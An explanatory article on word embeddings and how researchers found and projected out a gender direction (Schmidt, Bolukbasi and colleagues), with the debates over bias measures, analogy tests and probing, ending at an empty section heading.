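# Debiasing word embeddings, and what removing bias shows about what a model represents

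## Word vectors, directions and projections

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, its vector. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so programs that search, sort or translate text can compare words by doing arithmetic on their vectors. The vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text used to build the table. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found that much of the gender information in a popular embedding lay along a single direction in the vector space, and they tried to remove that direction, which they called debiasing. Others later applied the same operation to the inner layers of language models, often to learn what a model stores about a concept rather than to make it fairer. How much this can show depends on some simple geometry and a few distinctions that are easy to miss.

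### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Embedding methods follow the linguist J. R. Firth, who held in 1957, as *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) recalls, that a word gets its meaning from "the company it keeps". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned this into the two training schemes behind the word2vec software. One scheme averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word. The other, skip-gram, starts from a single word and predicts the words near it. Skip-gram gives every word $w$ a vector $v_w$ for its role as the starting word and a second vector $u_w$ for its role as a neighbour, and it computes the probability of seeing $c$ near $w$ as

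$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}$$

The dot in the formula is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Training adjusts the vectors in small steps to make the neighbours that occur in the text more probable. Computing the sum in the denominator is slow because it runs over the whole vocabulary, so *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with a faster task in which the program learns to tell a real neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random. Nobody labels the data or gives the program a list of capitals or female nouns.

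GloVe, the other widely used method, starts by tabulating how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole corpus (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014). It then chooses vectors by weighted least squares so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count. Skip-gram with random negative examples also amounts to compressing a table of co-occurrence statistics, as *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* explains. With either method, anything an embedding encodes about gender comes from how often words occur near each other.

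### Closeness, and why differences carry relations

A dot product grows when two vectors point the same way, but it also grows when either vector is long. Cosine similarity divides the length out:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Many researchers first rescale every word vector to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. In an embedding, a high cosine means that two words occur in similar contexts, but it does not show which feature of those contexts the words share.

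Differences between vectors are more specific. Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lies closer to *queen* than to any other word, and the second word2vec paper gives *Madrid* minus *Spain* plus *France*, which lands near *Paris*. An example in Pennington and colleagues shows where this comes from. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while for *gas* the ratio is 0.085. *Water* goes with both and *fashion* with neither, and their ratios are close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). So the ratio picks out what distinguishes ice from steam and cancels the rest. Now suppose the dot product of word $i$ with context word $k$ equals the logarithm of $P(k \mid i)$, the probability of finding $k$ near $i$. Subtracting the same equation for word $j$ gives

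$$(v_i - v_j) \cdot u_k = \log \frac{P(k \mid i)}{P(k \mid j)}$$

and the difference between two word vectors becomes a record of these ratios, one for every context word.

The analogy follows if the ratios match. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) points out that the *man* to *woman* ratio and the *king* to *queen* ratio are both near 1 for most contexts, such as *sleep*, *the* or *food*. For contexts like *dress*, *he* and *she*, both ratios depart from 1 in roughly the same way. Two vector differences are equal if they have the same dot product with every context vector, at least when the context vectors point in enough different directions. In real text, the ratios match only roughly.

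*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a model that explains why the ratios match. In this model, each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes (feminine or masculine, royal or common), and each attribute affects the word's co-occurrences independently of the others. The logarithm of the co-occurrence statistics is then a sum of separate contributions, one from each attribute. Switching one attribute therefore adds the same vector to any word, whatever its other attributes, and analogies hold exactly. The model also accounts for an earlier finding that an analogy survives even after researchers remove from the corpus the word pairs that exemplify it, such as *man* with *woman* and *king* with *queen*. If the model is right, deleting a few such pairs cannot remove gender, because it is spread across every gendered word's co-occurrences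 with the rest of the vocabulary.

Vector arithmetic solves fewer analogies than its reputation suggests. When the standard code searches for the word nearest to *king* − *man* + *woman*, it excludes those three words from the possible answers. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction for an embedding trained on Google News, and accuracy on the usual analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. Most of the wrong answers were words from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The restriction also affects claims about stereotypes, since the query "he is to doctor as she is to" returns *nurse* with it and *doctor* without it. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases but think analogies are a poor way to find them. The results support this view, because the offset between *he* and *she* is real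 but often too small to bring the result closer to another word than to the starting word.

### Directions, subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector of length 1 used as an axis. The dot product of a word vector with a direction is the word's component along it, a single signed number. Researchers estimate the gender direction, for instance, from differences between word vectors, such as *she* minus *he*. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of one or more directions. One direction spans a line, two span a plane, and so on up to the full space, which has 300 dimensions in the Google News embedding.

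A projection drops the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace. For a single direction $g$ the formula is

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\, g$$

The vector $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1, and a word at $w = (2, 1)$ has the component $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$ along it. Subtracting $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $w$ leaves $w' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of $w'$ with $g$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so $w'$ has no component along $g$. A second word at $(0.2, -1.4)$ has the component $-1$ along $g$, and removing it also gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. The two words differed only along $g$, so no method can tell them apart from their projected vectors.

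This projection is orthogonal because it moves each word at right angles to the subspace it keeps. An oblique projection moves words at another angle. For example, moving $(2, 1)$ horizontally to about $(-1.33, 1)$ also makes its dot product with $g$ zero, but moves the word 3.33 units instead of 2. To remove a subspace of several dimensions orthogonally, one picks perpendicular directions that span it and subtracts the word's component along each.

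A two-dimensional example makes removal look more thorough than it is. In the Google News embedding, removing one direction leaves 299 dimensions unchanged, and words that differed along $g$ will usually differ in some of those too. If those differences correlate with the difference along $g$, anyone with the remaining coordinates can guess the missing one, even though the projection set it to zero.

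### Fixed vectors and vectors in context

An embedding table has one vector for *read*, whether it is in the present or past tense. A language model starts with such a table, but each of its layers then recomputes every word's vector using the words around it. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, gave the same word in different sentences. All three gave *dog* different vectors in a sentence about a dog running on a road and in one about a dog with bacon on its back. On average, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5 per cent of the variation in a word's vectors across contexts. Both the fixed and the contextual vectors are representations, a term that covers any vector a model computes for a word or a text.

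Cosine similarities are also harder to interpret for contextual vectors. Ethayarajh found that the vectors in GPT-2's last layer occupy such a narrow cone that two words picked at random have a cosine of almost 1. If random pairs average 0.99, two occurrences of *dog* with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair, even though 0.95 would ordinarily mean that the model hardly distinguishes them. Anyone who applies a measure of association designed for static word vectors to a language model therefore needs a baseline from the same model and layer.

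### Readable, used, harmful

Researchers usually find out what a representation contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the vectors, without changing the model. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes $a \cdot h + b$ for a vector $h$ and classifies $h$ by the sign of the result, so the probe consists of a direction $a$ and a threshold set by $b$. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed word embeddings.

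A successful probe shows that a property is readable, meaning that some class of classifiers can read it. But a flexible probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang, whose method Belinkov reviews, train the same kind of probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Linear probes tend to do well in that comparison and nonlinear ones badly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, count it as an improper use of probing to conclude that a property is absent because a probe did poorly; the probe may have been too weak.

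A probe's success does not show that the model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still predict it from the models' representations. To establish that a model uses a property, a researcher has to change the representation, for example by projecting out the probe's direction, and observe the output. If the model then does much worse at a task, that is evidence that the information contributed to the task, though an imprecise removal can damage other concepts and produce the same drop. If performance does not change, the model may still have used the information. Barez and colleagues note that it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route.

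Whether an embedding harms people depends on how a system uses it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, imagine a search for a computer science doctoral student at a university whose student pages are identical except for the names. The embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, which anyone can check from the vectors. A search engine that ranked pages by closeness to the query would therefore place John's page above Mary's, putting her at a disadvantage. The example is hypothetical, and each step needs its own evidence. An engine that ignored first names would not produce this ranking, even with the same embedding.

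In work on embeddings, "bias" usually means a statistical association between a word and a social group. *Nurse* lies fairly near both *woman* and *man*, since all three are words for people, but Bolukbasi and colleagues object that the distances are unequal. They accept unequal distances for *brother*, which is male by definition, so the measure depends on somebody's judgement of which words ought to be neutral. An older sense of "bias" concerns treatment. Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote in 1996, in a passage that *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes, of computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". An embedding that nobody has used can be biased in the statistical sense without having affected how anyone is treated.

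Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, measured how much research had conflated the two senses. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings, and classified the harms that each paper gave as its motive and the harms that its methods addressed. Thirty papers cited allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite downstream effects as their motive without measuring them. Blodgett and colleagues also count demeaning or stereotyped portrayals as representational harms, which are bad in themselves, whether or not they lead to unfair allocation. That seems correct for text or search results that people see, but it is harder to apply to a vector inside a program, which affects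 people only through the program's output.

People remove a concept for two reasons. System builders want *nurse* to be equally far from *he* and *she*, so that nothing downstream can pick up the stereotype, and they want *father* to stay near *man*. Researchers who study models want to remove one concept, hold everything else fixed, and see what the model can no longer do. Both need the removal to be complete and to leave everything else intact. If some information about the concept remains, downstream systems can still pick up the stereotype, and researchers cannot tell whether the model ignored the concept or kept using what remained.

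## Finding and removing the gender direction, 2015 to 2016

In an October 2015 blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary*, Ben Schmidt asked what the relations between words would look like if language had no gendered patterns. He had trained a 500-dimensional skip-gram embedding on about 14 million student reviews of teachers from RateMyProfessors. He subtracted the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* to get a gender direction. The words most closely aligned with this direction or its opposite included *jerk* for male teachers and *ditzy*, *flighty* and *goddess* for female ones.

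He removed gender by the orthogonal projection described above, which he called vector rejection. The operation can also separate the senses of an ambiguous word. In an embedding of old newspapers, rejecting *cashier*, *depositors* and *check* from *bank* left a vector close to *river*. To remove gender, he rejected *he* minus *she*, and then *man* minus *woman*, from every word in the table, including pronouns. These two directions are probably not perpendicular. If so, the second rejection puts back a little of the *he* minus *she* component that the first removed. Using two perpendicular directions in the same plane would have avoided this, though a small remainder matters little for exploring a vocabulary.

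The vectors for *he* and *she* differ by exactly *he* minus *she*, so removing that direction made them identical, and *he* necessarily became the nearest neighbour of *she*. *Guy* also rose from 1,826th nearest neighbour of *she* to about sixth, which was not guaranteed, while *ditzy* and *bubbly* dropped out of the top twenty. The word closest to *bossy* had been *pushy*, and removing gender brought *arrogant* and *cocky* fairly close too. This suggests that students use *bossy* for women in much the same contexts as they use *arrogant* for men.

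Schmidt then searched for what he called gendered synonyms, pairs of one male-leaning and one female-leaning word that become each other's closest match once gender is removed. He found 377. The first pair is *he* and *she*, and other early pairs include *genius* and *goddess*, *surgeon* and *nurse*, and *philosopher* and *sociologist*. He remarked that most academics would gain more from a review containing *genius* than one containing *goddess*, though students may mean the two as equal compliments.

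He wrote that the method lets a scholar "hyperfixate on gender", and that its point was to understand the world rather than change it. A reader of Language Log's *Bookworm on vector space models* (2015) thought that journalists might overstate this sort of work. The linguist running the blog replied that the post itself had balanced enthusiasm and scepticism well.

### One direction from ten word pairs

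Bolukbasi and colleagues, working independently, wanted to repair the Google News embedding and hoped to give programmers a version that could replace the original. To do this, they needed a good estimate of the gender direction, and they had to decide for every word whether gender belonged in its meaning.

*Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, an earlier workshop paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), used only *he* minus *she* as the gender direction. A single pair gives a noisy estimate because words have other uses. *Man* is also a verb and an exclamation, and people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one. The full paper, which Bolukbasi and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2016, combined ten pairs: *she* and *he*, *her* and *his*, *woman* and *man*, *Mary* and *John*, *herself* and *himself*, *daughter* and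 *son*, *mother* and *father*, *gal* and *guy*, *girl* and *boy*, and *female* and *male*.

To check the pairs, they asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk for words that are male or female by definition and words that are male or female by stereotype. They kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender in each list, then used each pair to classify every word by which member of the pair was closer to it. Using *she* and *he* classified 92 per cent of the definitional words correctly and 89 per cent of the stereotyped ones. The lowest scores were 75 per cent, for *Mary* and *John* on definitions and for *female* and *male* on stereotypes. The same differences that separate *waitress* from *menswear* also separate *sewing* from *football*, which suggests that the direction mixes meaning with stereotype.

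They combined the pairs by principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each pair is first centred on its own midpoint, so that its two words sit at plus and minus half their difference $d_i$. The top component is then the unit vector along which the differences are longest overall:

$$g = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{10} (d_i \cdot u)^2$$

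Centring each pair separately matters because subtracting the average of the ten differences instead would remove what they have in common, which is what the method is meant to find.

If the ten differences were parallel, one component would account for all their variance. If they were random vectors in 300 dimensions, they would be nearly perpendicular, and each component would account for roughly a tenth of the variance, with a gentle decline. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. They hypothesized that it captured gender and used it as the gender direction $g$, though their method also allows for a subspace of more dimensions.

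Later studies also found the steep drop but made it harder to interpret. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) repeated the analysis on GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. The top component held about 48 per cent of the variance and the first five nearly 80 per cent, so about half of what separates the paired words lies outside $g$. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, replicated a study of the word lists that researchers use to define such directions. Properly matched pairs almost always produced a dominant first component, while shuffling the partners usually gave a smoother decline. With shuffled gender words, the top component still picked out gendered vocabulary but no longer put male and female words at opposite ends. A mismatched pair such as *she* and *father* differs in grammar as well as gender, and nothing in the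 analysis identifies which difference the researcher meant to capture.

Even when researchers agree on a concept, the words they choose to represent it affect their results. Van der Togt and colleagues took the word lists that different published papers had used for "female" and measured how close each was to *unpleasantness* in the same embeddings. The results varied greatly from list to list.

### Direct and indirect bias

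With $g$ in hand, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the direct bias of an embedding as the average size of the gender component over a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} \lvert \cos(w, g) \rvert^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c = 0$, any overlap with $g$ counts in full, which might suit a program that ranks university applicants, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. With $c = 1$, the measure is the average overlap with $g$. That average was 0.08 over 327 occupations, and the authors concluded that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction.

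The occupations' score of 0.08 is less than twice what chance would give, since a random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed axis. The workshop paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues gives a more informative comparison. The components of crowd-suggested stereotype words along *he* minus *she* had a variance of 0.02, against 0.005 for other words picked at random. Measured by standard deviation, the stereotype words were spread about twice as widely along the axis as the random words.

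Direct bias misses associations among the neutral words themselves. Suppose someone deleted *he*, *she* and every other gendered word from the table. *Receptionist* would still lie closer to *softball* than to *football*, perhaps because both words keep female company in the news. To measure this indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each word vector into its part along $g$ and the rest, $w_\perp$, and asked what fraction of two words' similarity disappears along with $g$:

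$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{1}{w \cdot v}\left( w \cdot v - \frac{w_\perp \cdot v_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert \, \lVert v_\perp \rVert} \right)$$

Gender accounted for 67 per cent of the closeness of *receptionist* to *softball*, 38 per cent for *homemaker* and 35 per cent for *waitress*. At the other end of the axis, it accounted for 42 per cent of the closeness of *maestro* to *football* and 31 per cent for *businessman*. Words with an obvious connection to the sports were near zero, with *pitcher* at −1 per cent and *footballer* at 2 per cent, as they should be if the measure is working.

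$\beta$ equates gender with $g$, so if *receptionist* and *softball* also resemble each other along another axis that correlates with gender, $\beta$ counts that resemblance as legitimate. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" acknowledges that nobody had a ground truth for how much of any similarity is due to gender.

### From 218 gendered words to 6,449

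Bolukbasi and colleagues first had to decide which words were gendered and should be left unchanged. Gendered words are far fewer than neutral ones, so they listed the gendered words and treated all others as neutral. They cut the vocabulary to 26,377 lower-case words and short phrases, selected every word whose dictionary definition mentions a term such as *female*, *man*, *sister* or *husband*, and checked the selection by hand. They removed *mating*, because its definition mentions males and females but the word is specific to neither. When in doubt they treated a word as neutral, as with *vest*, which the dictionary defines as a man's garment. This left 218 gendered words.

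The authors call the choice subjective and say that it should ideally depend on the application. The list is indeed subjective. It includes *queen* and *uncle*, but also *housewife*, *maid*, *ballerina*, *handyman* and *obstetrics*, and *beard*, which they give as an example of a word with exceptions. The method does not remove any stereotypes these words carry.

The full embedding has 3 million entries, too many to sort by hand, so they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, on the 218 words against the rest of the small vocabulary. Applied to the full embedding, it brought the gendered set to 6,449 words. Its raw accuracy was well over 99 per cent, but calling every word neutral would also have been right 99.2 per cent of the time. When they weighted the two groups equally, accuracy was about 95 per cent. The F-score, which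 combines how many of the flagged words are truly gendered with how many gendered words get flagged, was only 0.63. A fair number of the 6,449 are therefore probably stereotyped words that will wrongly keep their gender, and some gendered words that the classifier missed will lose theirs.

### Neutralizing, equalizing and softening

The main procedure, hard debiasing, has two steps. Neutralizing removes the gender component from each neutral word and rescales the result to length 1:

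$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\, g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\, g \rVert}$$

Equalizing then adjusts the gendered pairs, because *she* and *he* differ in more than gender. The authors' example is *babysit*, which lies much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, by a wider margin than for other gendered pairs. Removing $g$ from *babysit* would not fix the part of that gap that lies off the axis. For each pair, let $\mu$ be the average of the two vectors, let the subscript $g$ mark the part of a vector along the gender direction, and let $\nu = \mu - \mu_g$. Each word $w$ in the pair becomes

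$$w' = \nu + \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\; \frac{w_g - \mu_g}{\lVert w_g - \mu_g \rVert}$$

Both words now have the same component $\nu$ orthogonal to the gender axis, and their components along the axis are equal and opposite. Subtracting $\mu_g$ is necessary because some pairs start with components of the same sign along $g$. In the Google News embedding, *male* and *female* both have a positive (female) component, so rescaling them without centring would have made them the same vector.

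A three-dimensional example shows both steps. Let $g = (1, 0, 0)$, so that the first coordinate is gender, and take four vectors of length 1:

- *nurse* = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- *receptionist* = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48)
- *she* = (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- *he* = (−0.8, 0, 0.6)

Neutralizing sets the first coordinate of the two occupations to zero and rescales each vector to length 1. *Nurse* becomes (0, 1, 0) and *receptionist* becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6). The pronouns average to $\mu = (-0.1, 0, 0.7)$, so $\nu = (0, 0, 0.7)$, and the square root is $\sqrt{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.714$. *She* becomes (0.714, 0, 0.7) and *he* becomes (−0.714, 0, 0.7). The cosines change as follows.

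| Pair | Original | After neutralizing | After equalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse*, *she* | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| *nurse*, *he* | −0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| *receptionist*, *she* | 0.744 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| *receptionist*, *he* | −0.192 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| *nurse*, *receptionist* | 0.872 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Neutralizing alone leaves *receptionist* closer to *she*, because the pronouns have different third coordinates. Equalizing makes it equally close to both pronouns. Bolukbasi and colleagues prove that this holds for any neutral word and any equalized pair, because a neutral word has no component along $g$ and the two words of an equalized pair differ only along $g$.

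The cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* falls only from 0.872 to 0.8, which makes $\beta$ about 8 per cent. The two words stay close mostly because of their second coordinate, and the example does not specify what that coordinate represents. It could be something harmless, such as the fact that both words name jobs. It could also be something that correlates with being a stereotypically female job, in which case the words' old gender association could still be inferred from the words near them. Later experiments tested real embeddings for this.

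Equalizing also erases differences that somebody may want. A program that predicts text ought to find "to grandfather a regulation" likelier than "to grandmother a regulation", and after equalizing it has less to go on. The authors therefore offered a gentler alternative, soft debiasing, which looks for a single linear map $T$ to apply to every word. With all the word vectors as the columns of a matrix $W$, and the neutral ones as the columns of $N$, it minimises

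$$\lVert (TW)^\top (TW) - W^\top W \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \, \lVert (TN)^\top (Tg) \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The left-hand term penalises any change in the dot products between words, and the right-hand term penalises whatever gender component the neutral words retain. A large $\lambda$ favours removal and a small one favours leaving the embedding alone. For a vocabulary of 400,000 words the left-hand matrices would have 400,000 rows and columns, but factorising $W$ shrinks the problem to a 300 by 300 matrix.

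In the workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried an early form of this method on 438 crowdsourced stereotyped words, fitting the map on 350 and testing it on the other 88. The variance of the test words along *he* minus *she* fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while that of random background words hardly changed, so the effect carried over to stereotyped words not used in the fitting. In the full paper, with $\lambda = 0.2$, soft debiasing removed less bias than hard debiasing did. The weighting may be part of the reason, because with 26,377 words the left-hand term adds up nearly 700 million entries, while the right-hand term has one entry for each neutral word.

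### Ratings, agreement and benchmarks

The best evidence that $g$ has something to do with stereotypes comes from people who never saw the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten US crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and compared the ratings with the occupations' positions along *she* minus *he*. *Homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist* and *librarian* were at the female end of that axis, and *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege* and *philosopher* were at the male end. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.51, where 1 would mean complete agreement. The relation is clear but loose, since *protege* and *skipper* are near the top of the male list and few people would name them as the most masculine jobs.

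The ordering was also stable across embeddings. When the authors placed the same occupations along *she* minus *he* in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, the two orderings correlated at 0.81. A quirk of word2vec or Google News is unlikely to explain this agreement, which may instead reflect habits shared by English text in general, as the authors believe.

Three standard tests measured whether debiasing had damaged the embedding. Two compare the closeness of word vectors with human ratings of similarity or relatedness, and the third is a set of analogies. Hard debiasing changed the first two scores from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and left the analogy score at 57.0. These results rule out general damage, but they show less about gender itself, because the procedure changes one dimension in 300 for most words and the tests mostly concern other things.

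The evidence that debiasing reduced indirect bias consisted only of examples. Before debiasing, the five occupations nearest the *softball* end of the line from *football* to *softball* were *pitcher*, *bookkeeper*, *receptionist*, *registered nurse* and *waitress*. Afterwards they were *pitcher*, *infielder*, *major leaguer*, *bookkeeper* and *investigator*. This is an improvement, but *bookkeeper* only moved from second place to fourth, and five words on one axis are a small sample.

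Kresin and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that removing the top component takes direct bias close to zero in three kinds of embedding. This has to happen if the direction removed is also the one used to measure bias, so the result is more a check on the software than a discovery about bias. Removing further components barely lowered direct bias and increasingly disturbed the words' nearest neighbours, while scores on WEAT, a separate test of association, changed unevenly.

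### The dispute over analogies

The result that made the paper famous was about analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided the usual puzzle, in which a person supplies three words and the program finds the fourth. They gave the program only *she* and *he* and let it look for pairs $x$ and $y$ that differ in the same way:

$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} \cos(\textit{she} - \textit{he},\; x - y) & \text{if } \lVert x - y \rVert \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

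The distance limit keeps the two words in each pair related in meaning. Without it, the most feminine partner for almost any word would be *her*. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs, and a majority called 19 per cent of them stereotyped, including *sewing* and *carpentry*, *nurse* and *surgeon*, and *housewife* and *shopkeeper*. In a new list generated after hard debiasing, the share fell to 6 per cent.

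That is a fall from 29 pairs to 9. The paper defines a majority as five or more workers, but in the ratings printed in its appendix, those counts match only the pairs that six or more workers marked. Including the pairs that five workers marked gives 38 and 13, which is still a large drop.

The fall in stereotyped pairs from 19 to 6 per cent cannot show whether gender information remains in the other 299 dimensions. After neutralizing, two neutral words differ only in directions perpendicular to $g$, and after equalizing, *she* minus *he* lies exactly along $g$. Any pair of neutral words therefore scores zero, so a pair such as *nurse* and *surgeon* cannot appear on the new list, whatever other traces of gender the two vectors contain. Every pair that does appear must include a word from the protected list. All nine surviving stereotyped pairs do, including *hostess* and *bartender*, *ballerina*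 and *dancer*, and *maid* and *housekeeper*. So do some odd pairs that nobody called stereotyped, such as *elephant* and *lion*, because *lion* is on the protected list of gendered words. The fall confirms that the procedure did what its formulas guarantee and that the protected list contains few words that offend people.

Nissim and colleagues objected to the starting figure as well. Their point that standard solvers cannot return a word from the question also applies to the paper's title. The analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" gives *homemaker* with this restriction and *computer programmer* without it. They ask what an unbiased embedding should return. If the right answer is the same profession, the solver cannot give it, and it is unfair to blame the embedding for a different answer.

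Bolukbasi and colleagues discuss the restriction in an appendix, but their own formula for finding pairs has a similar limitation. A word paired with itself has a difference of zero and so scores zero, so the formula can never produce "she is to doctor as he is to doctor". The formula was also never applied to *computer programmer*. Nissim and colleagues point out that this phrase ranks 57,255th by frequency, beyond the 50,000-word cut-off, and that the title analogy came from the standard solver.

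They say the formula leaves less room for a researcher's expectations because the user supplies two words instead of three, but they show that its settings affect the answer. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", the original settings give *midwife*. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives *nurse*, and one of 100,000 gives *gynecologist*. Lowering the distance limit from 1 to 0.8 gives *doctors*, and raising it to 1.2 gives *woman*. A reader could find the first three answers biased, reasonable or merely medical, and there is no correct answer to tune the settings against.

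Their most damaging example comes from a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. Its first version reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally entered the query backwards, so the embedding had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had still found it among the top answers and read it as evidence of bias against black people. In a corrected version, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average, and almost any word can be found that far down a list of candidates.

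Part of the analogy evidence still holds. The restriction on returning input words applied both before and after debiasing, so it cannot explain a change between the two. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with *nurse*, and the debiased one completed it with *physician*, which is what one would expect if *doctor* were the best match but was excluded as an input word.

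Most of the paper's other findings do not involve analogies. The dominant component among ten pair differences, the 0.51 correlation with human ratings, the 0.81 correlation between embeddings, direct bias and $\beta$ all come from components along a direction. These measures detect a gender offset even when it is too small to change the answer to an analogy.

### When projection amounts to retraining

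A mathematical question remained open in 2016. Subtracting a component from a finished vector is a crude operation, and nobody had shown that the result resembles what an embedding would have learned from text without the bias. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that under certain conditions the two are equivalent. Let $M$ be the table of co-occurrence statistics behind a skip-gram or GloVe embedding. Call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to *man* and *woman* if its entries for the two are equal, $M_{w,\text{man}} = M_{w,\text{woman}}$. If the vectors' dot products reproduce the table exactly, this means that $w$ has the same dot product with the context vectors of both words. If the context vectors are also scaled copies of the word vectors, the condition becomes

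$$w \cdot (\textit{man} - \textit{woman}) = 0$$

and projecting out *man* minus *woman* makes it true for every remaining word.

Bolukbasi and colleagues departed from these conditions in two ways. First, they began by rescaling all vectors to length 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that a vector's length contains information about the word's frequency, and that without it the vectors no longer reproduce the table. They raise the same objection to DirectBias, which uses cosines and so can overstate how gendered a word is. Second, the 2016 method removes only the top component, while the proof requires removing the whole subspace spanned by the pair differences, which can have up to ten dimensions for ten pairs. Equalizing moves the vectors for listed pairs such as *she* and *he* so that neutral words are equally close to both, but this does not recover the vectors of an unbiased corpus.

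Even the ideal version guarantees an absence of bias only for the listed pairs. An embedding that is unbiased with respect to *man* and *woman* may still be biased with respect to *policeman* and *policewoman*, because the difference vectors of the two pairs need not be parallel. Adding more pairs would extend the guarantee, but each further dimension removed disrupts more of the neighbourhoods that make the embedding useful, an effect that Kresin and colleagues measured.

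### Why not debias society instead

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should try to fix society instead. They replied that computer systems are part of society and increasingly use embeddings, so reducing bias in embeddings could contribute "in a small way" to reducing it elsewhere. At the very least, they argued, machine learning should not make bias worse. They granted that the statistics behind a stereotype, such as that most programmers are men, might be useful in a particular application, but they recommended erring on the side of neutrality because amplifying bias seemed the greater risk.

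Comparing an embedding to a mirror is not quite accurate. In written English, *male nurse* is several times as frequent as *female nurse*, because writers tend to mention what they find unusual. A program that counted such phrases would classify nursing as a male profession. The embedding places *nurse* nearer to *woman* because it learns from all the contexts in which a word appears, not just phrases that state gender. Here it comes closer to what people believe than the simple counts do.

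To test whether training also exaggerates the associations, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared a word's gender component in a skip-gram embedding with the value implied by the co-occurrence statistics of its corpus. On average, training made the great majority of words no more gendered than they were in the text, but it amplified the association for words with a gender stereotype, such as *nurse*. This gives some support to the concern about amplification in the 2016 paper. The example there was a hypothetical search engine that used word vectors, whereas this amplification occurs earlier, when the vectors are trained.

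## What association tests found in word embeddings

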